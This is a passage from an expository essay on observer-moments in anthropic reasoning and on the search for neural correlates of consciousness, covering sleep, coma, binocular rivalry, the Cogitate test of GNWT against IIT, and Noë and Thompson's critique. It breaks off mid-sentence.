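# Conscious content, its neural correlates, and the cases of dreamless sleep and coma

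## What is an observer-moment, and what is its content?

An observer-moment is a brief stretch of an observer's existence. The term is used in anthropic reasoning, the branch of probability that studies what people can infer from the fact that they exist, and exist here and now. Some people use it to mean a slice of a person's time, while others use it to mean an experience.

An observer-moment can be defined as a slice of an observer's time or as an experience. For most of a waking day, both definitions count the same moments, but they can differ when the observer is unconscious. Suppose a woman is reading in bed at 11 p.m. She sees the page, hears rain on the window and feels the weight of the blanket. At 2 a.m. she is asleep and not dreaming, and a year later a head injury puts her in a coma. She is alive and her brain is active at all three times. If an observer-moment is a slice of an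 observer's time, each of these times contains one, provided that she is still an observer while unconscious. If it is an experience, 11 p.m. contains one, but 2 a.m. and the coma do only if there is something it is like to be her then. The definitions also differ on what an observer-moment contains. On the first, its content is a state of her brain, while on the second, its content at 11 p.m. is the page, the rain and the blanket.

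### Why anyone counts moments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an observer-moment as "a brief time-segment of an observer" in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). He needed a unit to count for the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), the rule that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from its reference class, the set of observer-moments among which you count your own. By this rule, a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another should be two-thirds confident at any point that he is in the first room. Cosmologists have the same problem, because in a big enough universe somebody somewhere makes almost any observation by fluke. A theory therefore gains little support from predicting that some observer-moments would see what we see, and its support depends on the share that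 would.

The share of observer-moments of a given kind depends on how observers' lives are divided into moments. Bostrom argues that the length of the moments does not matter as long as they are all equal. It is less obvious what they should be equal in, but he suggests subjective time. By this he means how much cognition and experience took place in an interval, not how long it felt, which people often misjudge. If two similar minds run on two computers and one computer is faster, it produces more observer-moments per second. Bostrom adds that the rest of the chapter does not depend on this suggestion.

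An hour of dreamless sleep contains as many observer-moments as the hour before bed if they are counted by clock time, but none if they are counted by experience. It may contain some if they are counted by cognition. *Spontaneous thoughts and experiences across wakefulness and sleep*, a review chapter by Boulakis, Demertzi and colleagues, reports that sleepers can process sensory input in surprisingly complex ways. Bostrom used "cognition" and "experience" together, and there is seldom a reason to separate them for a waking person.

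Other passages suggest measuring observer-moments by clock time. In *Forecast for the Next Eon* (2002), the cosmologist Milan Ćirković quotes one in which Bostrom proposes to "chop up the stretch of time an observer exists" into moments, a stretch that includes sleep. Ćirković liked the unit because one can assign fewer moments to a future form of life with a slower metabolic rate and otherwise calculate as before.

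In the doctoral thesis *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Bostrom (2000) ruled out stones as observers because a stone cannot bet or be wrong, and because nobody could be unsure whether they were the man in one room or the stone in the next. Bostrom also listed possible borderline cases, including chimpanzees, people who lack the relevant information, people who happen not to be thinking about the question, and superintelligent computers. Sleepers and coma patients are not on the list, though a person in dreamless sleep cannot bet either.

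Some writers define observer-moments in terms of experience. For Hal Finney (2005), in *Re: Which is Fundamental?*, observer-moments "are our raw experiences of the world", and the world is the hypothesis that explains them. The physicist Don Page, in *Typicality Defended* (2007), calls them conscious perceptions, each consisting of everything one is consciously aware of at once. On either definition, a dreamless sleeper has no observer-moment at 2 a.m., if dreamless sleep really is free of experience.

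### Where the term comes from

The idea took shape on the everything-list, an email discussion group about the hypothesis that all possible universes exist, and it had a slightly different name there. On 9 June 1998 the list's founder, the cryptographer Wei Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, wrote *I* for the set of all "observer-instants" and *Q* for a probability measure over that set, a rule that gives each instant its share of the total. Dai offered four candidates for the rule. In one of them every possible world has a prior weight, and the observer-instants in a world split that weight equally:

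Q(i) ∝ UP(w) / N(w)

Here UP(w) is the weight of the world w, which is larger for worlds that a short computer program can describe, and N(w) is the number of observer-instants in it. Bostrom's formal statement of the SSSA two years later has the same structure, a prior for each world divided by the number of observer-moments there. Dai had already noted that N(w) depends on what one counts as an observer, a weakness that affected two of the other candidates less.

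Dai had also described the "total measure of observer-instants" as the fraction of the universe, over its whole history, that consists of observers. Bostrom (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, asked on another mailing list what that fraction could be if its numerator and denominator were both infinite, and why it should matter where in the universe the observers are. Dai's description is physical, so a sleeping body would presumably add as much to the measure as a waking one.

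The proposal to sample moments instead of people came in a post of 18 May 1999, *Re: QTI, SSI (fwd)*. The archive doesn't name the sender, who was very probably Hal Finney, a software developer and cryptographer. Within two weeks Dai credited the "Strong SSA" to "Hal and Nick", a remark preserved in the reply by Hal (1999), *Re: practical reasoning and strong SSA*. Finney had also been writing about "observer-instants" on the list since January.

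The May post begins by criticizing the older Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random draw from all observers. The word "observer" brings in personal identity: I am the same observer today as yesterday, so my whole life counts as a single draw. Finney (if it was Finney) wanted every moment to count as a separate draw. A moment includes memories of the past, but its probability need not equal that of the remembered moment. Suppose you step into a machine that makes 100 indistinguishable copies of you. The moment just after copying may be much more probable than the moment just before, even though you experience one following the other as usual.

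Finney had doubted this a few months earlier. Dai (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, quotes Finney's worry that consciousness would have to spend an instant in Hal Finney in 1999, then jump back to a slave in ancient Rome. Dai answered that nothing jumps, and that the forward flow of consciousness is an illusion. Anyone who wants to keep the flow has to work out where it leads. One possibility Dai gave was that most threads end or converge on "null experiences", which Dai associated with unconsciousness. Dai did not say whether a null experience is an observer-moment with no content or no observer-moment at all.

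### Physical and psychological observer-moments

By 2005 the list had used the term "observer-moment" for years, and George Levy, a member, thought it was causing confusion. On 20 June, in *What is an observer moment?*, Levy (2005) proposed splitting the term in two.

Levy defines a physical observer-moment as the observer's quantum state together with all the consistent histories that could have led to it. It includes a light cone, the region of space and time that could have influenced the observer's present state or that this state could influence. Because a quantum state is compatible with more than one history, a single physical observer-moment has several pasts and many futures. It cannot have a duplicate within the same visible universe, though copies could exist farther away or in other universes. The no-cloning theorem rules out perfectly copying an arbitrary quantum state, and Levy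 adds that two identical physical moments would have identical light cones, which would make them the same moment within a visible universe. So nobody can raise the measure of a physical observer-moment, its weight when observer-moments are counted, by copying it within its light cone.

A psychological observer-moment is a set of observer states that the observer cannot tell apart by any subjective test. Levy calls this definition much looser and notes that one psychological observer-moment can cover many physical ones. The set may even contain states whose histories contradict each other. Levy was unsure whether to allow this, and considered building psychological moments only out of physical ones to exclude it.

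The woman in bed shows how physical and psychological observer-moments differ. When a molecule drifts across a synapse and a few cells fire a thousandth of a second later than they might have, she is in a new physical observer-moment. She notices nothing, so her psychological observer-moment is the same. Levy gives two answers to how much measure this psychological moment has. From the physical point of view, it contains many physical moments, so its measure can be high or low. From the psychological point of view, adding physical moments that the subject cannot tell apart adds nothing. Levy ends by describing a psychological first person who "can surf simultaneously" through many physical moments.

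The light cones and the no-cloning theorem make Levy's physical moment far finer than anything a neuroscientist could measure. The distinction survives without them. One can identify a moment by the physical state of the observer, described as finely as one's purpose requires, or by what the subject could tell apart from the inside. Bostrom has a close relative of the second idea: two observer-moments are subjectively indistinguishable if they cannot tell which of the two they are. A moment with a pain in the toe and a moment with a pain in the finger fail that test, since each can identify itself by its pain. Brains in slightly different states pass it if the subjects cannot perceive the difference. (It is a further question whether "cannot tell apart" sorts moments into tidy groups, since imperceptible steps can add up to a perceptible one.)

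Levy did not discuss sleep, and the definition is hard to apply there because a dreamless sleeper performs no subjective tests. One could say that none of her states is distinguishable from any other, which makes the whole night, or a whole coma, a single psychological moment. One could also say that a test needs someone to take it, so there are no psychological moments at all. In both cases, physical moments pass at their usual rate.

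### Content, level and vehicle

Phenomenal content is what a conscious state is like for its subject, such as red on the left or the sound of rain. Boulakis and colleagues use "contents of consciousness" in nearly this sense, for the phenomenal properties of specific experiences. They contrast it with the "state" of consciousness, the overall condition of being awake, asleep or under anaesthetic. Clinicians more often speak of the level of consciousness, and a standard diagram in their field plots level against content. The woman's level may stay the same through a chapter while the content changes with every line.

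Anyone who is conscious of something is conscious. It is less certain that anyone who is conscious is conscious of something, because people sometimes report a blank mind. Boulakis and colleagues report that when experimenters interrupt volunteers and ask what was on their minds, they answer "nothing", or something close to it, around 10–15% of the time. Experienced meditators also describe contentless states. Nobody has settled whether a blank is a brief lapse of consciousness during wakefulness or a failure to notice and remember what was there. The physiology suggests low arousal. Slow waves like those of sleep tend to appear in the brain before such reports, and activity drops across parietal, occipital and thalamic areas. Low arousal fits both explanations, since a drowsy brain might produce less experience or might keep a poorer record of it. So even the 11 p.m. slice may lack content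 in the phenomenal sense.

Philosophers also distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing. The word "red" means a colour but can be printed in black ink. Similarly, when the woman sees a red patch on her left, the cells in her visual cortex that first respond to it are in the right half of her brain, and none of them is red. The properties of an experience therefore need not be properties of the tissue, and a scan that finds nothing red gives us information only about the vehicle. Representation also requires less than experience does. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature of a room and in that thin sense represents it, though hardly anyone supposes the strip has experiences. A brain at 2 a.m. could likewise represent a noise in the street without any phenomenal content.

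Most people in this debate accept that experience supervenes on the physical, whatever its vehicle turns out to be. This means that there is no difference in experience without some physical difference. If two brains are in exactly the same state, their experiences are alike, but different brain states may also go with the same experience, as Levy's psychological moments require. Bostrom makes a similar assumption about epistemic states, meaning what a subject knows and believes, when he says that two brains in precisely the same state are subjectively indistinguishable. Supervenience is only a claim about how the facts vary together, so one can accept it and still deny that experiences are brain states, or hold that two identical brains share a single experience.

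### What researchers record

Most of the evidence about the woman's brain at night would come from two instruments. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up small voltage changes that large groups of cortical cells produce together. It follows activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which trail neural activity by several seconds. It locates activity to within a few millimetres, though breathing and heart rate also affect the signal. Researchers use EEG, eye movements and muscle tone to divide sleep into REM and NREM sleep. REM sleep has rapid eye movements and a fast, low-voltage EEG rather like that of waking. NREM sleep lacks these eye movements and has three stages: N1, the drift into sleep; N2, with short bursts of faster rhythm; and N3, the deepest, which large slow waves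 dominate. No single stage is the dreamless one, since sleepers can alternate between dreaming and not dreaming within N2 alone.

A patient in a coma does not open her eyes, has no sleep-wake cycle, and does not respond to stimulation. Comas seldom last more than a few weeks. Patients who survive without recovering awareness pass into unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state, in which their eyes open and close but their behaviour shows no awareness. Patients in the minimally conscious state show small but definite signs of awareness that come and go, such as following an instruction on some tries or tracking a mirror with their eyes. Doctors diagnose all three conditions mainly from the patient's behaviour at the bedside.

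## How is a conscious experience matched to activity in the brain?

Electrodes and scanners record brain activity. To infer from a recording what the person was experiencing, researchers need to know which activity goes with which experience, and they have mostly tried to learn this from people who are awake and can report what they see. In 1990, the biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch made this a research programme by proposing to look for neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs). *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2025) defines an NCC as the minimal neural mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for a particular conscious percept, such as seeing a face.

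Crick and Koch's first candidate for the neural correlate of consciousness was a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second in the cortex. By the end of the decade, other researchers had proposed clusters of cells in the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex), levels of certain brain chemicals, and neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Crick and Koch later suspected that the correlate might involve only some thousands of neurons. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2000) listed these proposals, doubted that the number of neurons was so small, and asked what exactly a neural correlate of consciousness is.

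### What the definition asks for

Correlation requires only that two things go together over a range of cases. Whether an experience is identical to the brain activity that goes with it is a separate question on Chalmers's list, and people who disagree about it can run the same experiment and accept the same result.

Chalmers requires the brain state to be sufficient for the experience, so that whenever the brain is in that state, the person has the experience. The state doesn't have to be necessary. Suppose activity in either of two systems is enough for pain, and the two don't always occur together. Both seem to be correlates of pain, even though a person can be in pain while one of them is absent. So if researchers know one correlate of hearing and can't find it in the brain of the woman asleep at 2 a.m., she may still be hearing something through another.

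Sufficiency alone lets in too much. The state of the whole brain is sufficient for pain, and so is the state of any pain system plus whatever tissue lies next to it. Chalmers therefore requires a minimal system, one with no smaller part that would do the job. (There is a wrinkle here. If many cells carry the same information, each small group of them might qualify as a correlate by itself. Chalmers suggests counting them together when their states always vary together.)

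The hardest part is deciding what range of cases the correlation has to cover. The range can't include every possible case, because almost nobody thinks that the inferior temporal cortex would produce visual experience if it were removed, kept in a jar and made to fire in the right way. Ordinary life alone is too narrow a range. When someone reads a page, light affects the retina, then the early visual areas, then the later ones, and the states of all of them match what the reader sees, so the retina would count as a correlate of vision. To separate the stages, experimenters have to use unusual inputs or stimulate the brain directly. Chalmers allows both, as long as the stimulation is limited.

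He leaves out brain damage, which is more controversial because neuroscientists often argue from it. If an area is damaged and the experience survives, they conclude that the area was not the correlate. Chalmers's objection is that damage can change how the rest of the brain works. A correlate may support experience only because of its effects elsewhere, so a cut just downstream could remove the experience while the correlate goes on firing, and this wouldn't show that it had never been the correlate. In Chalmers's view damage gives indirect evidence at best. The definition then comes out roughly as follows:

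A neural system N is a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) if, in a normally working brain, each relevant state of N is sufficient for a corresponding conscious state, and this is not true of any smaller part of N.

The words "in a normally working brain" cover the blood supply, the heartbeat and everything else that neurons need in order to work. Chalmers calls the small system the core NCC. The total NCC, in his terms, is everything physically required for the experience, which would include a large part of the brain. Researchers are nearly always looking for the core. But a core NCC found in healthy volunteers is weaker evidence about someone in a coma than it might seem, because her brain may no longer meet the condition under which the correlation held.

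### Being conscious, and being conscious of something

A correlate of being conscious at all would be a neural system whose state differs between conscious and unconscious people, whatever the conscious ones are experiencing. A correlate of a particular content would be a system whose state differs between, for example, seeing a horizontal line and seeing a vertical one. Chalmers also describes correlates of background states, such as being awake, dreaming or being under hypnosis. The psychiatrist Allan Hobson proposed a correlate of this kind, assigning waking, REM sleep and NREM sleep to different regions in a three-dimensional space of brain chemical levels.

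The brain systems that correlate with being conscious at all may be quite different from those that correlate with particular contents of consciousness. When Chalmers wrote, the thalamus and its exchanges with the cortex seemed the best place to look for the first, and the cortex itself the best place to look for the second. Stockart and colleagues add that the two depend on each other, because a person's overall state normally determines whether specific contents can occur. A correlate of being conscious would be more useful for counting observer-moments by experience, because it would help to decide whether the woman has any experience at 2 a.m., while correlates of content would help to identify what she is experiencing at 11 p.m.

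Chalmers adds a further requirement for the correlates of content. Any neural state can be the correlate of dreaming so long as it goes with dreaming, but the correlate of seeing a horizontal line must represent a horizontal line. Researchers find out what a cell represents from its receptive field, the part of the scene and the kind of stimulus that make it fire. This lets them predict what an animal will see in conditions they haven't tested, which they couldn't do with an arbitrary list of brain states paired with experiences. Whether a brain state and an experience can have the same content is disputed.

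### Binocular rivalry

Most searches for the correlates of content use the contrastive method. The experimenter keeps the stimulus the same, sorts the trials by whether the subject experienced it, and compares brain activity in the two groups. In binocular rivalry, for example, one eye gets horizontal stripes and the other gets vertical stripes. Most people see the two alternate, with an occasional patchwork in between, rather than a grid. The light entering their eyes stays the same throughout, so the stimulus can't explain brain activity that changes each time the stripes appear to change.

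Nikos Logothetis and colleagues matched experience to brain activity in monkeys in the late 1980s and the 1990s. They trained the animals to press one bar for one kind of image and another bar for another kind, using images such as stripes, faces and sunbursts. They used electrodes in the cortex to find which cells fired for which image. Then they showed a different image to each eye and watched which bar the monkey pressed. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, many cells tuned to vertical stripes kept firing while the monkey reported horizontal ones. In the inferior temporal cortex, almost all of the relevant cells tuned to the image the monkey reported fired, and almost none of those tuned to the other image did. When the monkey's report changed, the firing switched too.

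Chalmers took this as evidence against V1 and in favour of the inferior temporal cortex, or of something further along the pathway. But the result relies on the monkey's bar press to show what it saw. Janis Hesse and Doris Tsao later recorded from face-selective cells in the inferior temporal cortex using a design that needed no report. Dehaene (2026) said in a lecture at the Collège de France that the cells' firing carried information about the suppressed face as well as the one the monkey saw. So these cells can respond to an image that the monkey isn't conscious of. Dehaene concluded that the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is one of the strongest correlates of consciousness. This agrees with the theory he has long defended, which other researchers dispute.

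### The trouble with reports

When a person presses a button to report seeing a stimulus, the brain activity on that trial includes planning and making the press. This activity is missing or different when the person saw nothing, so comparing seen and unseen trials picks up some of the consequences of an experience along with its correlate. The comparison can also pick up causes, since people are more likely to notice a faint stimulus when they are alert or happen to be attending to the right place. Stockart and colleagues call the activity that reflects the experience itself the "proper NCC", and they note that far more studies have tried to remove the consequences than the causes.

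No-report experiments infer what a person experienced without asking at the time. Some rely on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible while busy with something else. Volunteers do a task at the centre of a screen while shapes appear around it. The experimenter then tells them about the shapes, and they repeat the task, this time noticing them. In a last phase the shapes become part of the task. Activity that appears as soon as people notice the shapes is a candidate for the proper NCC, but activity that appears only once the shapes are part of the task probably isn't. Other researchers track involuntary eye movements that follow what a person sees, or vary the strength of the stimuli and assume that people see the strong ones.

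These designs changed what many researchers count as a correlate. If a difference between seen and unseen trials disappears when nobody has to report, they usually attribute it to later processing. But scalp EEG and fMRI can miss a brief signal from a small group of cells, so the difference may still be there. Electrodes inside monkeys' brains have shown clear prefrontal activity in no-report experiments where non-invasive methods had not. In inattentional blindness experiments, some supposedly unseen trials may include a weak experience. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study in eLife, found that people who denied noticing anything could still guess the location or colour of the stimulus better than chance. The study also included trials on which nothing appeared, and these showed that people tend to answer "no" when they are unsure.

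In a newer design, reported in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, people played an engaging video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background for half a second. On a third of the trials, the researchers paused the game just afterwards and asked whether people had seen anything. They trained a program on these trials to tell "seen" from "unseen" by brain signals, then used it to label the rest, on which nobody had to answer. Most of the data therefore involve no report. However, because the labels come from brain signals, some difference in brain activity between the two groups is built in. The program may also have learned features of the report trials that have little to do with seeing.

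Recordings from inside the human skull help with the problem of weak signals. Surgeons implant electrodes in some people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and many of these patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. The signal is ten to a hundred times clearer than on the scalp, and each of the larger contacts picks up activity from a few millimetres of tissue. But surgeons choose the locations for medical reasons, so some parts of the brain, often at the back, have few electrodes or none. These patients' brains may also differ from other people's. Stockart and colleagues reviewed 37 articles from this kind of work, published between 2001 and 2025, and warn that even the most precise recording can't separate an experience from its causes and consequences unless the experiment is designed to do so.

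### The Cogitate test

By the 2020s there were more than two dozen theories of consciousness, and their supporters mostly tested them separately. In the best-known attempt to test theories against each other, supporters of two rival theories agreed on an experiment and on what would count as failure, and a neutral team collected and analysed the data. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration. The group, the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

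According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Dehaene helped to develop, a person becomes conscious of something when a network of brain areas amplifies information about it and broadcasts that information widely. Supporters call the amplification "ignition" and think the prefrontal cortex is central to it. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters expect the network with the most phi to lie mainly at the back of the cortex.

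Of the experiment's 256 participants, 120 lay in an fMRI scanner, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the tiny magnetic fields that neural activity produces, and 34 were epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. They looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and were turned to the left, to the right or to the front. In each block, they had to spot two particular targets. When the targets were a face and an object, for example, letters were irrelevant. All the images were clearly visible, and a surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant ones too. The team used a third of the MEG and fMRI data to tune its analyses, then ran them on data from the remaining 65 MEG and 73 fMRI participants.

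The researchers first asked where in the brain they could find information about what people saw. They trained a pattern classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings into types, on part of the data and tested it on the rest. To test whether it could tell faces from objects, they trained it on trials where the category didn't matter to the task and tested it on trials where it did, or the reverse, so that it couldn't succeed by picking up signs of the task.

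| What the classifier told apart | Chance | Method | Back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object | 50% | implanted electrodes | over 95% | about 70% |
| Face or object | 50% | fMRI | about 75% | about 60% |
| Direction a face was turned | 33% | implanted electrodes | about 95% | not above chance |
| Direction a face was turned | 33% | fMRI | about 45% | not above chance |
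| Direction a face was turned | 33% | MEG | about 75% | 35% |

The prefrontal cortex carried the category of the image but very little information about its orientation, and the 35% may be signal leaking from areas further back. Adding prefrontal data to data from the back of the cortex did not improve the classifiers' performance. Participants had clearly seen which way the faces were turned, so if the workspace broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, as GNWT's supporters hold, the prefrontal cortex should have carried the orientation too.

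The next test was of timing. IIT's supporters had predicted activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the image was visible. GNWT's supporters had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished, with the content stored silently in between. Of 657 electrodes at the back, 25 stayed active for as long as the image was visible. That was enough for IIT's prediction to pass, but only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces did so, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second while the person still saw the face. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts GNWT's supporters had predicted. One did in a looser analysis, but its bursts came earlier than they had expected. A weak signal is unlikely to explain this result, since prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the same images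 appeared, and visual areas responded when they vanished.

The disagreement about timing affects what counts as an observer-moment. On GNWT's account, the workspace is quiet midway through a 1.5-second look at a face, though the experience continues, so a physical observer-moment defined by what the brain is actively doing at that instant could miss the experience. On IIT's account, the relevant activity lasts as long as the experience. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on the Cogitate study, question the assumption behind both predictions, that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious representations. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), they blame the field's impasse on this belief and suggest that experience may be more irregular. If they are right, it will be harder to divide a waking hour into equal moments of subjective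 time, as Bostrom proposed.

The last prediction concerned connections between brain areas. IIT's supporters expected areas that respond to faces or objects to stay synchronized with early visual areas in the fast gamma rhythm while a person was looking. GNWT's supporters expected a brief synchronization with the prefrontal cortex. The measure both sides had chosen in advance supported neither prediction. A second, exploratory measure showed brief connections of both kinds, which fits GNWT better. But only 12 of the relevant electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the test of IIT's prediction was far weaker.

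Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They regard the lack of lasting synchronization as the most direct challenge to IIT, and the lack of a burst of activity when the image disappeared as the most serious challenge to GNWT. They also concede that their study may track how the brain processes an image rather than the conscious experience of it, since participants saw every image and there was no unseen condition to compare. They respond that they set out to test the theories' predictions, and that because the images were clear and fully attended, a failed prediction can't be attributed to a faint stimulus.

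Researchers disagree about how much the failures count against the theories. The experiment tested where each theory's supporters think the mechanism sits in the brain, not the mathematical core of IIT or the computational core of GNWT. Chis-Ciure (2026) argues in *No Support Beyond Reach* that this invites people to count a success for the whole theory but a failure only against some detail, such as electrode placement or the choice of frequency band. He proposes that a success should support only the parts of a theory that the matching failure would have counted against, and that both sides should write down which parts those are before the data arrive. By that rule, passing the synchronization test would have supported only a claim about the back of the cortex.

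### Tests since Cogitate

Few further results of this kind have appeared. As of September 2025, Cogitate was the only project in its funder's series of adversarial collaborations to have published results, according to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*. Since then, several teams have published detailed plans. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Animal recordings could capture the firing of individual neurons, which the Cogitate data lacked.

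Another group, INTREPID, is comparing IIT with two theories that start from the idea that the brain predicts its sensory input. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe one of its experiments in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*. It uses an illusion in which a still spot beside a moving pattern fades from view while remaining on the screen. In one condition, participants move their eyes to where the spot was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the whole display moves, so that the retina receives the same input. If the spot reappears sooner when people move their eyes, this favours the theory that conscious content changes only when the brain actively samples the world. If it doesn't, this counts against the theory. Data collection was under way when the plan was published in December 2025.

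A second INTREPID experiment concerns the blind spot, the small part of each eye's field where the retina has no receptors. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, IIT's supporters predict that differences in how neurons are connected will distort a person's sense of space even where the neurons are silent. If the experiment supports this prediction, two brains with exactly the same activity could have different experiences because their wiring differs, and a physical observer-moment would have to include the wiring.

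Some researchers doubt that testing theories against each other will settle much. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports on a paper in *Neuron* by Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, who think the grand theories have not proved useful. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* instead attributes much of the trouble with Cogitate to the measurements. Each such project also takes years and compares only two or three theories, whose supporters can revise them afterwards.

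### Reading content from the brain

Cogitate's accuracy figures are among the best available for broad categories of image, but they don't show that anyone could read a single moment of one person's experience with 95% reliability. The classifier for implanted electrodes used signals pooled from 29 patients, and the 95% for a face's direction came after the researchers had averaged groups of similar trials. That figure therefore reflects what a category of experience has in common across many presentations. The choices were also few, and telling a face from an object falls far short of listing everything the woman sees, hears and feels at 11 p.m.

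Recordings of single neurons allow finer distinctions. In the 2026 lecture, Dehaene reported that researchers can use the activity of groups of prefrontal neurons to tell which of 10 to 15 pictures is on the screen, even when five pictures go by in half a second. Cogitate, which used larger electrodes, found no information in the prefrontal cortex about which face or object a person was looking at. The information may have been there in a pattern too fine for those electrodes to detect, or its presence may vary between people and circumstances. A classifier's failure to decode information is weak evidence that the information is absent.

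Decoding also works on people who are falling asleep, though less well. For *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep* (2013), Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues had three volunteers doze in an fMRI scanner, woke them repeatedly at the start of sleep, and asked what they had just been seeing. The researchers had trained classifiers on the volunteers' brain activity while they were awake and looking at pictures. When the classifiers had to choose between two kinds of content, such as a person or a building, they were right about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. So at least some of the activity patterns that occur when people see something also occur when they imagine it at sleep onset. The researchers could check the classifiers' choices only against what the volunteers remembered, so they could not test decoding of imagery that left no memory.

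Successful decoding shows that an outside observer with a good program and enough data can extract information from brain activity, but not that the rest of the brain uses that information or that the person experiences it. Ferrante and colleagues therefore counted their decoding test as non-critical for IIT, which concerns what a network does to itself, not what an outside observer could learn from it. For example, when two colours of equal brightness alternate quickly, people see a single fused colour while the activity of colour cells in V1 alternates. A classifier with access to those cells could detect an alternation that the person never saw. Similarly, a classifier could use the state of the retina to identify much of what is on the page in front of the woman in bed.

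Electrical stimulation gives better evidence that the brain uses the activity of a particular group of cells. Researchers in William Newsome's laboratory stimulated the visual cortex of monkeys to study the correlates of perceived motion. If directly stimulating a group of cells changes what an animal reports, something downstream depends on those cells. This doesn't show that the cells are the NCC, since stimulating the retina can also change what a person sees. To identify the NCC, researchers would have to stimulate the system at different points and find that the experience always follows the state of one of them.

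## Do brain states have the same content as the experiences they go with?

Chalmers thinks the neural correlate of seeing a horizontal line must represent a horizontal line. Many vision researchers work on a similar assumption. They find cells that fire for faces, check that these cells fire when someone sees a face, and conclude they have found the correlate or come close to it. Noë and Thompson (2004), in *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, argued that this conclusion doesn't follow, because brain states and experiences have different kinds of content.

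### The matching-content doctrine

Alva Noë and Evan Thompson, both philosophers, call their target the matching-content doctrine. It holds that for every visual experience E there is a neural representational system N such that:

1. N is the smallest neural representational system whose activity is sufficient for E.
2. The content of N matches the content of E.

Someone can accept that a brain state is sufficient for an experience and reject the claim that the two have the same content. Many researchers want both claims to hold because they hope to explain experiences as well as predict them. Suppose a man sees a bright patch next to a darker one. If nothing in the correlated brain activity corresponded to the two patches or to the difference in brightness between them, we couldn't explain why that activity went with this experience rather than another. So researchers expect a one-to-one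 mapping, under some description, between features of the experience and features of the activity. The mapping needn't be spatial, as long as the neural system represents, in whatever code, that there are two patches and that one is brighter.

### The edge of a page

The woman reading in bed sees the vertical edge of the page. A cell in her visual cortex fires most when a vertical edge falls on one small patch of her retina. Researchers describe the cell's content by its receptive field, so its content is roughly "vertical edge here", where "here" is a place relative to where her eyes are pointing.

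Her experience also has a vertical edge in it, so the cell and the experience agree. Noë and Thompson say that agreement is weaker than a match. A photograph of birds crossing a blue sky agrees with the sentence "there are several birds flying across a blue sky", but the photograph also shows the exact shade of blue and how the birds are arranged. In their view, the binocular rivalry experiments with monkeys found agreement, and researchers took it for a match. They then argue that a match is unlikely to turn up at all:

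1. If the doctrine is true, some neural system has the same content as the woman's experience.
2. The content that researchers attribute to neural systems is receptive-field content, or something they build out of it.
3. The content of her experience is coherent, comes from a point of view, and depends on attention and action.
4. Receptive-field content has none of these features.
5. So no neural system, as researchers standardly describe such systems, has the same content as her experience.

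Coherence is the way the parts of a scene depend on each other. Someone looking at a white page in front of a dark blanket sees the edge as the page's edge. Noë and Thompson doubt that anyone can see a figure without seeing it against some background, so they don't think one group of cells could supply the figure and another the background. An obvious reply is that the groups link up by firing in step. Cells with separate receptive fields tend to do this, at around 40 cycles per second, when a single continuous object stimulates them, but they tend to fire out of step when stimulated by two objects moving in opposite directions. Noë and Thompson accept that this synchrony reflects how people group what they see. But experimenters have found some of it in anaesthetized animals, which had no visual experience for it to match.

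The second missing feature is the point of view. The page is in front of the woman, tilted towards her and within reach. Noë and Thompson argue that a neural system helps her find her way around this space but has no position in it and no access to it as a space centred on a perceiver.

Attention and action matter because she is aware of more than she strictly sees. Her thumb covers part of the page, yet the edge seems to her to carry on behind it. Noë and Thompson, whose own example is a cat behind a picket fence, explain this by her practical understanding that she could move her thumb or her head and bring the rest into view. Similarly, they say, human vision is poor away from the centre, but the room doesn't seem to her to dissolve at the sides, because she is ready to look there. They conclude that seeing is an activity that takes time and not a series of snapshots. If they are right,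 the state of her brain at an instant is too brief to contain a visual experience. It may also leave out part of what the experience depends on, since the activity involves her eyes, her head and the page. In that case, a physical observer-moment would have to last longer than a brain state and include more than the brain.

They add that the cell doesn't have even the content "vertical edge here" on its own. Experimenters usually map a receptive field while a monkey stares at a spot with its head fixed in place. In freer conditions, the responses of visual cells change with sounds, the task, and the animal's posture and attention.

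### What the critics said

Bartlett and McLaughlin (2004), in *Have Noe and Thompson cast doubt on the neural correlates of consciousness*, read each of the arguments as a modus tollens, an argument of this form:

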